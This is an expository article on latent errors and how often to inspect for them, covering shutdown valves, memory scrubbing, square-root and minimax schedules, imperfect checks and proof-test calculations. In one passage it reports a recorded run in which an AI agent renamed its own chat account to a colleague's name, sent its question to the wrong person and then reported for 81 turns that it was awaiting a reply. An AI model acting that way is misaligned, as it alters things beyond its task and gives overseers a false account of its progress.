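# Latent errors, scrubbing and optimal inspection intervals

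## Hidden faults and why they are looked for on a schedule

Equipment and stored information can go wrong long before anyone notices, because nothing is using the damaged part. Engineers call this undetected wrong state a latent error, and they look for such errors by testing valves, rereading computer memory and auditing records on a schedule. Each check takes time and resources, but errors stay in place longer when checks are less frequent, so somebody has to decide how often to check. The theory of optimal inspection intervals is a mathematical treatment of that decision.

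An emergency shutdown valve on an offshore pipeline can have a hidden fault. The valve sits on the riser, the length of pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. It stays open for nearly all of its life, but in an emergency it must close to cut the platform off from the contents of the pipeline. If salt and corrosion seize it open, production carries on as before, because production needs the valve open. UKOPA's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2025), a safety alert from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, describes a valve whose closing spring came loose, apparently because the rods that held it had corroded. The valve stayed open, and the platform lost its primary means of isolation.

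*Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Goff, 2016) surveyed British operators about valve failures they had reported to the safety regulator. The operators cited seizure or sticking in 23 incidents and corrosion in 24. Tests revealed about two-thirds of the failures, and the rest were discovered when the valve was needed in operation and failed. Most of the failures came within a year of the last test, but a few valves had gone untested for seven or eight years, well beyond the intervals their operators claimed to follow.

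### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The total state includes physical condition as well as stored information, so the definitions apply to a valve as well as a computer. If corrosion seizes a shutdown valve in the open position, the corrosion is the fault, the seized mechanism is the error, and the failure occurs when the shutdown signal arrives and the valve stays open.

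A fault is dormant if it has not yet produced an error. *A Realistic Evaluation of Memory Hardware Errors and Software System Susceptibility*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, traces mysterious drops in the readings of a heart-rate monitor for newborn babies to a single memory bit stuck at 1. The fault is dormant as long as the program stores a 1 in that bit, because the content is correct. When the program writes a 0 there, the bit stays at 1. The wrong content is an error, which stays latent until something reads the bit or a check finds it. The failure occurs when the monitor displays a false heart rate.

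An inspection that finds latent errors may be useless for finding dormant faults. In memory scrubbing, the hardware reads stored data on a schedule, corrects any errors and writes the data back. This does not expose a stuck bit that happens to hold the right value, but Li and colleagues point out that writing varying values into the memory does.

Other fields use the words differently, mostly because they draw the boundary of the system elsewhere. An engineer who looks after only the valve will say that it has already failed, while one who looks after the whole platform will say that the platform contains an error. Valve engineers therefore use the term "dangerous undetected failures", and storage researchers "latent faults", for what Avižienis and colleagues would call latent errors.

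Not every latent error causes a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that the system may never need the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it first. The danger of an error depends partly on its detection delay, the time between when it arises and when it is found. If checks occur at a fixed interval τ and always find the error, and errors are equally likely to arise at any moment, the average delay is τ/2. A valve that seizes between yearly tests will have been stuck for six months on average when the test reveals it, assuming that no emergency reveals it first.

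### How an error comes to light

*Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook for oil and gas engineers, lists automatic self-tests, manual functional tests and real demands as the ways hidden failures are found. The same division works outside that industry if "demand" means any use of the damaged part.

Waiting for use to reveal a fault takes no planning, but it is usually the worst way to find one. Hauge and colleagues remark that a fault detected during a real demand on a safety function is detected too late. In archives, use is also too rare to reveal many faults. Baker, Shah and colleagues observe in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that a large archive may serve its users at a high rate while the average item goes untouched, so errors accumulate in the items nobody requests.

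Continuous monitoring can bring the detection delay close to zero for some errors. For example, the electronics in a pressure sensor can detect at once that the signal has vanished or drifted out of range. Self-tests never catch everything, however. A monitor on a stationary valve can confirm that the valve is open, but not that it would close.

That leaves the scheduled check, a deliberate look at a set time. Scrubs are scheduled checks, as are proof tests, which exercise emergency equipment to reveal hidden failures, and state audits, which compare what an AI agent believes, has stored or has changed with independent evidence. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* recognises only four types of scheduled task for complex equipment, and one is inspection for failures that have already happened unnoticed by the operating crew.

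Only scheduled checks require someone to choose an interval. Nobody chooses when an emergency will come, and continuous monitoring leaves no gap to adjust. The choice of interval, τ (or k, where it is more natural to count steps than hours), trades the cost of checking against the harm of finding a fault late. In the simplest models, the best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a check. In practice, ordinary use can sometimes serve as a check. When a plant shuts down for an unrelated reason, its valves close, and Hauge and colleagues allow the shutdown records to replace a test if they contain what a test would have recorded.

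### Why delay does harm

Delay can do harm in quite different ways, and each needs its own model.

The danger with the shutdown valve is that it won't work when someone needs it. If the valve seizes in January and is freed after a test in June, the only consequence is a repair, provided no emergency occurred in between. The harm depends on the chance of a demand on the valve during the detection delay, so a model has to include how often demands occur as well as how often valves seize.

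Stored data are also at risk from a second error, which together with the first can exceed what the system can correct. Server memory often has error-correcting codes, extra bits that allow the hardware to repair one wrong bit in a word and detect two. A single flipped bit therefore does no damage, so it can go unnoticed. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this kind of masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. The same is true of copies of a file, and Baker and colleagues advise scrubbing an archive while there is still a good copy to repair the bad one. The second error can occur whether or not anyone requests the data, so the calculation includes the error rate twice and leaves out the rate of demands.

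In a long computation, the damage from an error spreads because later work builds on it. If an intermediate result goes wrong in the third hour and a check finds it in the tenth, the seven hours of work in between are suspect. The usual remedy is checkpoint and rollback, in which the system saves its state from time to time, returns to a state saved before the error and redoes the work from there. The harm grows with the amount of work done since the error arose, and it grows further if the system has saved a corrupted state and must go back past it.

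AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses tools and acts over many steps, suffer from this last kind of harm in ways that rollback may not fix. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some software was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different person, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The latent error was the false belief that Alex had received the question, and all 81 turns depended on it. Restoring the agent's earlier memory would have removed the belief, but the account would have kept its new name.

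| Setting | Latent error | Check | Cost of a check | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory word | A flipped bit | Scrub | Energy, and competition with running programs for memory access | A second flipped bit puts the word beyond correction |
| Shutdown valve | A valve seized open | Proof test | Staff time and interrupted production | The valve stays open in an emergency |
| Long computation | A wrong intermediate result | Verification of the current state | Computing time | All work since the error needs redoing |
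| An agent's notes | A false statement stored as fact | State audit | Time, further model calls, perhaps a person's attention | Later decisions rest on the statement, and some actions are irreversible |

The drawbacks in the table affect practice. Operators keep scrubbing slow to save energy and to avoid slowing other programs. Li and colleagues give 1.5 hours per gigabyte as a typical speed. At that speed, one pass over a server with 4 gigabytes of memory takes about six hours.

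### Constant rates and independent errors

Most models of inspection assume a constant error rate, which means that a working part is equally likely to go wrong in the next hour however long it has already worked. The rate is usually written as λ for errors per unit of time, or ε for errors per step. The chance that an error has arisen by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

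The assumption of a constant rate suits some errors better than others. Li and colleagues accept it for bits flipped by stray particles, which are as likely to strike an old chip as a new one. For lasting hardware defects, they fitted a curve with a shape parameter of 0.11, where 1 would mean a constant rate and lower values mean a rate that starts high and then falls. Valves, by contrast, may seize more often as they age. Hauge and colleagues concede that a constant rate may be a simplification for some equipment.

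Modellers also tend to assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The probabilities can then be multiplied, so if each of two valves on a pipe has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck, the chance that both are stuck is 1 in 10,000. But if half of the sticking comes from a shared cause that always disables both valves, such as a bad batch of lubricant, the chance is about 1 in 200, some fifty times higher. Baker and colleagues cite a six-month log of a farm of 368 disks in which a single power outage accounted for 22 per cent of all machine restarts, and they regard independence as one of the dangerous assumptions of storage design. Independence is probably the most damaging assumption to get wrong, because duplicate equipment is useful only to the extent that the duplicates fail separately.

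Checks can miss errors at random or because of a blind spot. A random miss is an error that a check overlooks by chance and may find if repeated. Intermittent faults often cause these misses because they produce errors under conditions that are hard to reproduce. A blind spot is a class of errors that a given check can never find, however often anyone repeats it. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve that closes in a routine test but has too weak an actuator to close against the high pressure of a real emergency. Lundteigen (2007) calls such cases "test independent failures" because functional testing cannot detect them and only a real demand will. Checks on stored information also have blind spots. An integrity check can confirm that a note in an agent's memory is exactly what the agent wrote, but Wang and colleagues observe that an intact note can still be false.

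A check may miss errors at random or be blind to a particular class of them, and one trial is not enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose one check misses each error with a probability of 10 per cent, independently each time, and another always misses a class that makes up 10 per cent of all errors. Both find 90 per cent of errors on the first attempt. After three attempts, the first check has left 1 error in 1,000 undetected, while the second still leaves 1 in 10. Shortening the interval therefore helps only with random misses, and finding the remaining errors requires a different check.

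### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Mathematical models can be used to calculate the best inspection interval under given assumptions and how much it changes when an assumption changes, but they cannot establish that the assumptions hold for a particular valve or memory chip. Hauge and colleagues describe their own results as a basis for comparing designs and following trends, not as true values.

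Field records supply the rates that the models need, but they contain only what somebody found and wrote down. Goff notes that reports to the British regulator were sparse until the middle of 2009 and that gaps remained afterwards. Li and colleagues distrusted ordinary error logs for a similar reason. If maintenance suspends monitoring, faulty parts accumulate unseen and then appear in the log as a sudden batch. Better detection can also make the error rate appear to rise when the hardware has not changed.

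Accident reports are the best place to see blind spots and shared causes, because a real demand tests the whole safety system at once. NOPSEMA, the Australian offshore safety regulator, described a gas plant restarting after an electrical fault. A closed shutdown valve leaked, the pressure rose, and two relief valves failed to open at their set pressure. A last-resort disk then burst and released the gas to the flare. If the failures were independent, three in one event should be extremely rare. The report shows that they can coincide, but not how often, because nobody writes reports about restarts in which the relief valves work.

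Experiments can measure detection delay directly, because the experimenter plants an error at a known moment and then varies the interval between checks. However, planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Recorded runs of AI agents avoid this problem but have others. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how often errors arise in agent runs generally. They also had a language model do the labelling and did not measure how well human annotators would have agreed.

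## Theory: how often to check one unit whose failure is hidden

The simplest model of inspection has one unit, which fails at random at a constant rate λ. A failure stays hidden until the next check, which always finds it, and the unit then goes back into service in working order. Each check costs c, and each hour of undetected failure costs L in lost output, spoiled goods or exposure to danger. The problem is to choose the interval τ between checks that minimizes the average cost per hour.

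### The square-root rule

With one check every τ hours, checking costs c/τ per hour. Failures arise λ times per hour and each goes unnoticed for τ/2 hours on average, so they cost λ × L × τ/2 per hour. The total is

cost per hour ≈ c/τ + λLτ/2

The formula is approximate because it does not account for a failed unit being unable to fail again before its repair. The correction is negligible when λτ is far below 1.

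Making the interval slightly longer reduces the cost of checking at the rate c/τ² and raises the cost of undetected failure at the rate λL/2. The best interval is the one at which these two rates are equal:

τ = √(2c/(λL))

Suppose a check costs 100, an hour of undetected failure costs 50, and λ is 0.0001 per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours. Then 2c/(λL) is 200/0.005 = 40,000, and the best interval is its square root, 200 hours. Checks and undetected failures each cost 0.5 per hour, for a total of 1.0. The two costs are always equal at the best interval, so an operator who spends far more on checks than undetected failures cost is checking too often.

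*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, notes that the formula has the same form as a classical rule for reordering stock. Each order, like each check, has a fixed cost, and storage costs grow with the time between orders, as the cost of undetected failure grows with the time between checks. The chapter also gives an exact equation for the interval that minimises the expected cost up to detection, e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ = λc/L. Its solution in the example is 199.3 hours, so the approximation is good enough in practice.

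The cost changes slowly around the best interval:

| Interval (hours) | Checks, per hour | Undetected failure, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 800 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |

An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25 per cent more. In general, an interval r times the best one multiplies the cost by (r + 1/r)/2, whatever the values of c, L and λ. Raz and a co-author found a similarly flat optimum when they searched numerically for the best interval in a model that allowed for inspection errors.

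This flatness helps because few operators know λ accurately. Suppose the true rate is 0.0004, four times what the operator believes. The best interval is then 100 hours, at a cost of 2.0 per hour, and keeping to 200 hours raises the cost to 2.5. Even with the best interval, the higher failure rate would have raised the cost from 1.0 to 2.0, so the mistake about λ adds only 0.5. However, a tenfold mistake raises the cost 74 per cent above the minimum for the true rate, and a hundredfold mistake raises it to five times that minimum. The same figures apply to mistakes about L, which is often harder to estimate than λ.

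Checks also provide data for estimating λ. Mengert, Davin and Weinstock (1996), in *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units*, devised a method for the US Federal Railroad Administration that resets the interval according to the share of units found failed in the previous round. The method is to divide a large population into equal groups, inspect the groups in turn and repair failed units. In their worked example of 12,000 light bulbs, the interval shortens from 12 months to 7. The method aims to keep the share of failed units below a ceiling rather than to minimise cost, but the same counts can be used to estimate λ for the square-root rule. At a constant failure rate, the share failed at each check is about λτ. If 1,000 units checked every 200 hours yield 20 failures per round, λ is about 0.0001 per hour. With 80 failures per round, λ is about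 0.0004 per hour, and the rule gives an interval half as long.

### Exact schedules for units that age

Equal intervals are best only when λ is constant. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan posed the general problem in 1963, for a unit that may become more likely to fail as it ages. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in a journal paper likewise titled *Inspection policies*, restate it as follows. The unit starts work at time 0, and F(t) is the probability that it has failed by time t, with density f(t). The operator chooses check times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. Every check is instantaneous, harmless and certain to find a failure, and the process ends when one does. If the unit fails at time t, between the checks at tₖ and tₖ₊₁, the operator pays for k + 1 checks and for the wait until the last of them:

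cost = c(k + 1) + L(tₖ₊₁ − t)

The best schedule minimises the average of this cost over all the times at which the unit might fail. To see what it must satisfy, imagine postponing the check at tₖ by one minute. Any failure that has already happened since the previous check now lasts a minute longer. On the other hand, the check now catches a failure that happens during that minute, which would otherwise have waited until tₖ₊₁ and required another check. At the optimum the expected loss and the expected saving are equal:

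L[F(tₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁)] = f(tₖ)[c + L(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)]

Rearranging this gives the next interval from the times already fixed:

tₖ₊₁ − tₖ = [F(tₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁)]/f(tₖ) − c/L

The whole schedule therefore follows from the first check time, t₁, which Barlow, Hunter and Proschan find by trial and error. They start with the t₁ at which the expected loss from undetected failure before the first check equals the cost of a check. For a constant λ, this is almost exactly the square-root interval. They then compute the later times in turn, reducing t₁ if any interval is longer than the one before it and increasing t₁ if any interval is negative. They repeat the calculation until the times are accurate enough.

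The procedure works only if the ratio f(t + Δ)/f(t) falls steadily as t increases, for any fixed step Δ. Such units become more likely to fail as they age, and the best intervals between their checks get shorter. *Inspection Policies* gives an example in which the failure rate is proportional to age, 63 per cent of units fail within 500 hours, and a check costs as much as 10 hours of undetected failure. The best check times are about 206, 308, 392 and 468 hours, so the first interval is about twice as long as the second.

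### Keller's continuous version

Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, avoided the trial and error by treating checks as a continuous flow. Let n(t) be the number of checks per hour at age t, and let h(t) be the hazard, meaning the failure rate of a unit that has survived to that age. The interval around age t is then 1/n(t) and the mean detection delay is half of that. A surviving unit costs

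c n(t) + L h(t)/(2n(t))

per hour, which is the earlier formula with 1/n(t) in place of τ and h(t) in place of λ. Minimising it separately at each age gives

n(t) = √(L h(t)/(2c))

The density of checks, n(t), is proportional to the square root of the hazard, so a unit that becomes four times as likely to fail needs checking twice as often. To set the timetable, the operator integrates n(t) from time 0 and checks the unit whenever the running total reaches a whole number.

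This method also covers hazards that fall with age, which the procedure of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan excludes. For example, on the curve that Li and colleagues fitted to lasting memory defects, the hazard falls to about an eighth of its value when age increases tenfold, so the intervals should be nearly three times as long.

Keller's method assumes checks are frequent enough to be treated as a continuous flow, which is doubtful for the first few. In the textbook example, it puts the first check at 178 hours instead of 206, but the error has little effect on cost. Kaio and Osaki compared schedules for a unit with an average life of 200 hours and a hazard that starts at zero and rises towards a limit. The exact schedule cost 95.1 up to the detection of the failure, their own refinement of Keller's method cost 95.5, and two other shortcuts fell in between. Kaio and Osaki recommend using whichever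 method is convenient.

Ignoring the ageing altogether would raise the cost in this case to only about 5 per cent above the optimum. The square-root rule, with the average life in place of 1/λ, gives a check every 89 hours, and the same cost formula gives about 99.7 for those equal intervals. The convenience of a fixed calendar of checks may justify the difference.

### When nobody knows how the unit fails

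Keller also gave a minimax schedule for a unit whose probability of failure is unknown. This schedule minimizes the worst possible expected cost.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a unit that will leave service by a known time T. The worst-case expected cost is lowest when every failure time leads to the same expected total. If the unit fails later, the operator has already paid for more checks, so the delay before the failure is found needs to be shorter. Each additional check adds c to the total, and shortening the interval by 2c/L reduces the average cost of delay by c, so each interval should be 2c/L shorter than the one before.

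If a check costs 100 and an hour of undetected failure costs 50, each interval is 4 hours shorter than the one before. If T is 10,000 hours, the first interval is about 281 hours, the next is 277, and the schedule contains about 70 checks. The expected cost is close to √(cLT), or 7,070, no matter when the failure happens. Like the rest of Keller's method, this result assumes that a failure falls halfway between two checks on average.

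Such a schedule protects against every possible pattern of failure, but it makes no use of what the operator knows. Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, found the minimax schedule for an operator who knows that the hazard rises with age and knows one percentile of the lifetime, such as the age by which a tenth of units have failed. Beichelt (1981), in *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems*, covered complete and partial ignorance, with and without replacement of the failed unit. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extended Keller's approach to checks that take time or miss failures.

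### Checks that miss failures at random

Suppose that each check finds an existing failure with probability p, independently of earlier checks. The failure waits τ/2 on average for the first check. On average it takes 1/p checks to find it, so it waits through another 1/p − 1 intervals. The mean detection delay is

τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) = τ(1/p − 1/2)

Putting this delay into the cost per hour and minimising as before gives

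τ = √(c/(λL(1/p − 1/2)))

Kaio and Osaki reached an equivalent result by adding random misses to Keller's density. For the example with a best interval of 200 hours, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that a check finds the failure | Mean delay, in intervals | Best interval (hours) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 181 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 115 | 1.73 |
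| 0.1 | 9.50 | 46 | 4.36 |

Weaker checks should be more frequent, because failures last longer when checks can miss them, which makes it more valuable to check again soon. If a check finds only half of the failures but the operator believes it is perfect, the operator will keep checking every 200 hours, at a cost of 2.0 per hour instead of the 1.73 possible with the best interval.

The formula also implies that a perfect check is worth up to 2/p − 1 times the price of an imperfect one, or three times the price when p is 0.5. Spreading imperfect checks out is better than repeating them immediately, because the later check can also catch failures that have arisen in the meantime. Two checks in immediate succession, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, find 75 per cent of failures and together cost 200. The best schedule of such pairs costs 1.83 per hour, compared with 1.73 for the same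 kind of check made singly and more often.

The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Aral (2007), in *Scheduling Screening Inspections for Replaceable and Non-Replaceable Systems*, cites an estimate that mammography detects 77.6 per cent of breast cancers already present. If misses were independent, the mean delay with a yearly test would be about nine and a half months, compared with six for a test that missed nothing. But a tumour that is hard to see this year may be just as hard to see next year, and the delay would then be longer, or unlimited if the test cannot detect that tumour at all.

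Kaio and Osaki show that, even at a constant failure rate, if checks miss failures at random, the first interval should be slightly longer than the rest, which should all be equal. This is because a new unit certainly works, but one that has just passed a fallible check may already have failed. In their example with a 10 per cent chance of a miss, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and the others every 13.4.

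### False alarms and checks that take time

A check can also report a failure in a unit that works. If this happens in a proportion a of checks, and each false alarm costs A to investigate, the average check costs c + aA, and the square-root rule applies with this figure in place of c. If one check in ten raises a false alarm and each alarm costs 1,000, a check that costs 100 effectively costs 200, and the best interval rises from 200 to 283 hours. Random misses have the opposite effect and shorten the best interval.

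False alarms do more harm if nobody investigates them. In Kaio and Osaki's model, the first alarm ends the unit's service whether or not the unit has failed, so a false alarm wastes the rest of a working unit's life. At a constant failure rate, that remaining life averages 1/λ regardless of the unit's age, which would be 10,000 hours for the unit in the example.

The time a check takes matters mainly when the unit is out of service during the check. *Inspection Policies* shows that the same equations, with times in place of costs, give the schedule with the highest availability, which is the share of time the unit works. The time per check replaces c, and L becomes 1. If a check takes two hours and λ is 0.0001, the best interval is √(2 × 2/0.0001), which is again 200 hours. The results agree because a check that costs 100 is equivalent to two hours of undetected failure at 50 an hour. If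 a check both costs 100 and interrupts service for two hours at the same hourly loss, its effective cost is 200 and the best interval is 283 hours.

If the unit stays in service and its failure rate is constant, the duration of the check hardly affects the interval. In Kaio and Osaki's formula, a check of duration s lengthens the interval by a factor of about 1 + λs/2. In the example, a ten-hour check adds six minutes to the interval.

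These adjustments are approximations, and they may be too inaccurate for some combinations of misses, long checks and ageing. Parmigiani (1996), in *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, found the exact best schedule for checks that take time and can be wrong, under any failure distribution. He used dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions one at a time, and gave algorithms for computing the schedule.

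### Failures that eventually show themselves

Some hidden failures eventually produce symptoms, as when a slow leak leaves a puddle or a wrong entry in an account leads to a complaint. Sengupta (1980), in *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed*, studied a system that fails at one random time and shows symptoms at a later one. The operator learns of the failure from a check or from the symptoms, whichever comes first. Sengupta gives an iterative algorithm for finding the best schedule, but only for a restricted class of failure densities.

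Suppose that symptoms appear at a constant rate after the failure, with an average delay of m hours, and that checks are perfect. Without checks, the average loss per failure is L × m. Scheduled checks can improve on this only if c is less than λLm², or equivalently if m exceeds √(c/(λL)), which is 141 hours in the running example. Above that threshold, checks are worthwhile but can be less frequent than they would be without symptoms. The best interval is about 215 hours when m is 1,000 and 336 hours when m is 200. Waiting for symptoms is better than scheduling checks if they appear within 141 hours on average.

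This answer holds only if the symptoms themselves are harmless. They are not for a shutdown valve, where m is the time until the accident the valve was meant to prevent.

### Which assumption matters most

All of these schedules assume that checks do not influence failures. That holds for a corroding valve but not for a person trying to avoid detection. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who resumes paying just before each inspection. A fixed timetable is useless against him, so the inspector has to come at random. If visits are equally likely at any moment, with an average of n per hour, the mean delay before detection is 1/n, twice as long as with evenly spaced visits at the same rate. In the running example, the best random schedule has an average interval of 141 hours and costs 1.41 per hour, 41 per cent more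 than the best evenly spaced schedule.

The best inspection schedule for someone who reacts to checks may be random or periodic. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, consider a worker who may shirk on a long project. Random inspections are best if effort mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic inspections are best if it mainly speeds up a breakthrough.

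For a unit that cannot react, the most important assumption is that every hour of undetected failure does the same harm. The total loss is then proportional to the delay, and both the square root and the flat optimum depend on that. If an error spreads, as when staff copy a wrong price from one record into others, each hour does more harm than the last. When the total loss grows with the square of the delay, the best interval is proportional to the cube root of c/λ. The optimum is also less flat. Halving the best interval raises the combined loss from checking and failure by 42 per cent, and doubling it raises that loss by 67 per cent, so an operator in doubt should check too often rather than too seldom.

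Even when the hourly loss L is constant, people may be unable to agree on a figure for it, particularly when lives are at stake. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, considers an emergency generator whose failure matters only if the mains supply fails too. Besides the cheapest interval, he derives one that keeps the probability of finding the generator broken in a power cut below a chosen ceiling, which requires no value for L. At a constant failure rate the probability is about λτ/2, so a ceiling of 1 per cent with λ at 0.0001 per hour allows an interval of 200 hours. But the longest permissible interval is proportional to 1/λ, whereas the cheapest interval is proportional to 1/√λ. If the true failure rate is four times as high, the operator must check every 50 hours to stay within the ceiling, and checking every 200 hours raises the probability to almost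 4 per cent.

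## Theory: proof tests of equipment that acts only in an emergency

The square-root rule requires a price for an hour of undetected failure, and safety engineers usually avoid setting one when lives are at stake. Instead, a company or regulator sets a ceiling on the probability that the equipment will fail when needed in an emergency. The engineer calculates the longest interval between proof tests that keeps the probability below that ceiling.

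The ceiling comes from a judgement about tolerable risk. Suppose the pressure in a pipeline rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will accept one such event without a working valve every 1,000 years. The valve may then fail in at most 1 per cent of emergencies.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of maintenances following proof tests for the final element*, look for the maintenance policy that minimises the lifetime cost of a shutdown valve while meeting a strict safety requirement. If the cheapest test interval is shorter than the longest one permitted, the operator can use it. Otherwise, the operator has to use the longest permitted interval.

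### One channel

A channel is a set of equipment that can perform the safety function by itself, such as a pressure sensor, the controller that reads it and the valve that the controller closes. Engineers measure a channel's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). A demand is an emergency that requires the channel to act.

Suppose that a test at time 0 leaves the channel in working order and that hidden failures arise at a constant rate λ. The probability that the channel has failed by time t is then about λt. An emergency is equally likely at any moment before the next test at τ, so the relevant figure is the average of λt over the interval:

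PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The mean detection delay of τ/2 gives the same answer. At λ failures per hour, the channel spends a fraction λτ/2 of its time failed. The formula excludes repair time. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, consider the approximation sound when λτ is below 0.1.

If λ is 0.000001 per hour, or about one failure in 114 years, yearly tests give a PFDavg of 0.0044. Solving the formula for the test interval gives a maximum of twice the PFDavg ceiling divided by λ. With a ceiling of 0.01, the operator could wait up to 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, between tests of this channel.

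### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission supply the usual ceilings. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries, such as oil, gas and chemicals. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts rarely, typically less than once a year, the levels correspond to these ranges:

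| Safety integrity level | PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

To reach a safety integrity level, the standards require a minimum amount of duplicate equipment as well as a low PFDavg. The duplication is a defence against design flaws, which a calculation based on random failures ignores.

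Green and Bell work through a single-channel function with a λ of 0.0000016 per hour. Yearly tests give an average probability of failure on demand of 0.007, which is level 2. Tests every two years give 0.014, which is level 1, although the equipment is the same. The longest interval that keeps this function in level 2 is 12,500 hours, or about 17 months.

The probability of failure rises between tests and reaches λτ, twice the average, just before each one. In Green and Bell's example with yearly tests, it passes 0.01 after 6,250 hours, so the function is in the range of level 1 for the last 29 per cent of every year. Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, recommend calculating this share of time as well as the average.

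### Two channels and their shared failures

An operator can fit two valves in series on a pipe so that either one can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently and a technician tests both on the same day, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)². Its average over the interval is λ²τ²/3. This is a third higher than the square of λτ/2, because the risk for both valves peaks at the same time, just before the tests.

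Some failures disable both valves at once, such as those due to contaminated hydraulic fluid. Engineers usually describe them with a beta factor, β, the proportion of a channel's failures that have a cause in common with the other channel. A shared failure makes the pair behave like a single channel with a failure rate of βλ, so

PFDavg ≈ λ²τ²/3 + βλτ/2

The formula in IEC 61508 reduces to this when repairs are quick and β is small. For larger β, the independent term must also be multiplied by (1 − β)², which makes it slightly smaller.

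With λ at 0.000001 per hour and yearly tests, the independent term is 0.000026. If β is 10 per cent, the common-cause term is 0.00044, which is 17 times as large. The two terms are equal when β is 2λτ/3, or about 0.6 per cent here, so even a small shared proportion makes the common-cause term the larger of the two. Testing more often increases the ratio between them, because halving the interval divides the independent term by four but the common-cause term only by two.

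Contini and colleagues calculated the effect for channels with a λ of 0.000005 per hour and half-yearly tests:

| Share of failures with a common cause | PFDavg, two channels | PFDavg, three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00016 | 0.0000027 |
| 1% | 0.00027 | 0.00011 |
| 5% | 0.00069 | 0.00055 |
| 10% | 0.00123 | 0.00109 |

If the failures are independent, adding a third channel to a pair cuts the probability of failure on demand by a factor of 60. If 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, the third channel cuts it by only about a tenth, and the pair itself drops from safety integrity level 3 to level 2.

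The common-cause term also shortens the permitted interval. For two channels with a λ of 0.000001 per hour and a ceiling of 0.001, the interval could exceed six years if the channels failed independently. With a β of 10 per cent, it falls to about two years.

### Failures that the test cannot find

So far, we have assumed that every test is perfect. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen take this to mean that the test conditions are identical to those of a real emergency, the test reveals every dangerous hidden failure and causes no new ones, and repairs leave the channel as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but say they are sometimes realistic enough.

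Real tests are imperfect for practical reasons. Green and Bell mention technicians who test a system outside its normal operating conditions, do not look for blockages in the narrow pipes that carry pressure to a sensor, or do not confirm that a valve closes fully and tightly. A better test may be too dangerous. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016) point out in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* that engineers often cannot provoke a real upset in a chemical process just to test the protection.

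The proportion of dangerous hidden failures that a test can reveal is its proof test coverage, or PTC. The rest are in its blind spot. They stay until a demand exposes them or until a complete overhaul, which happens every T hours and restores the channel to new condition. In effect, one channel has two failure rates. Failures that the test can find arise at the rate PTC × λ and last τ/2 on average, while the others arise at the rate (1 − PTC) × λ and last T/2. Adding the two gives

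PFDavg = PTC·λτ/2 + (1 − PTC)·λT/2

Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a channel with a λ of 0.000001 per hour, yearly tests with 80 per cent coverage, and an overhaul every ten years. A perfect test would give 0.0044, as before. With the real test, the failures it can find contribute 0.0035 and those it misses contribute 0.0088, for a total of 0.0123, which moves the channel from level 2 down to level 1. The missed failures are a fifth of all failures but account for more than two-thirds of the risk, because they last ten times as long.

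More frequent testing reduces only the part that the test can find:

| Interval between tests | Findable failures | Blind spot | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.0070 | 0.0088 | 0.0158 |
| 1 year | 0.0035 | 0.0088 | 0.0123 |
| 4 months | 0.0012 | 0.0088 | 0.0099 |
| 1 month | 0.0003 | 0.0088 | 0.0091 |
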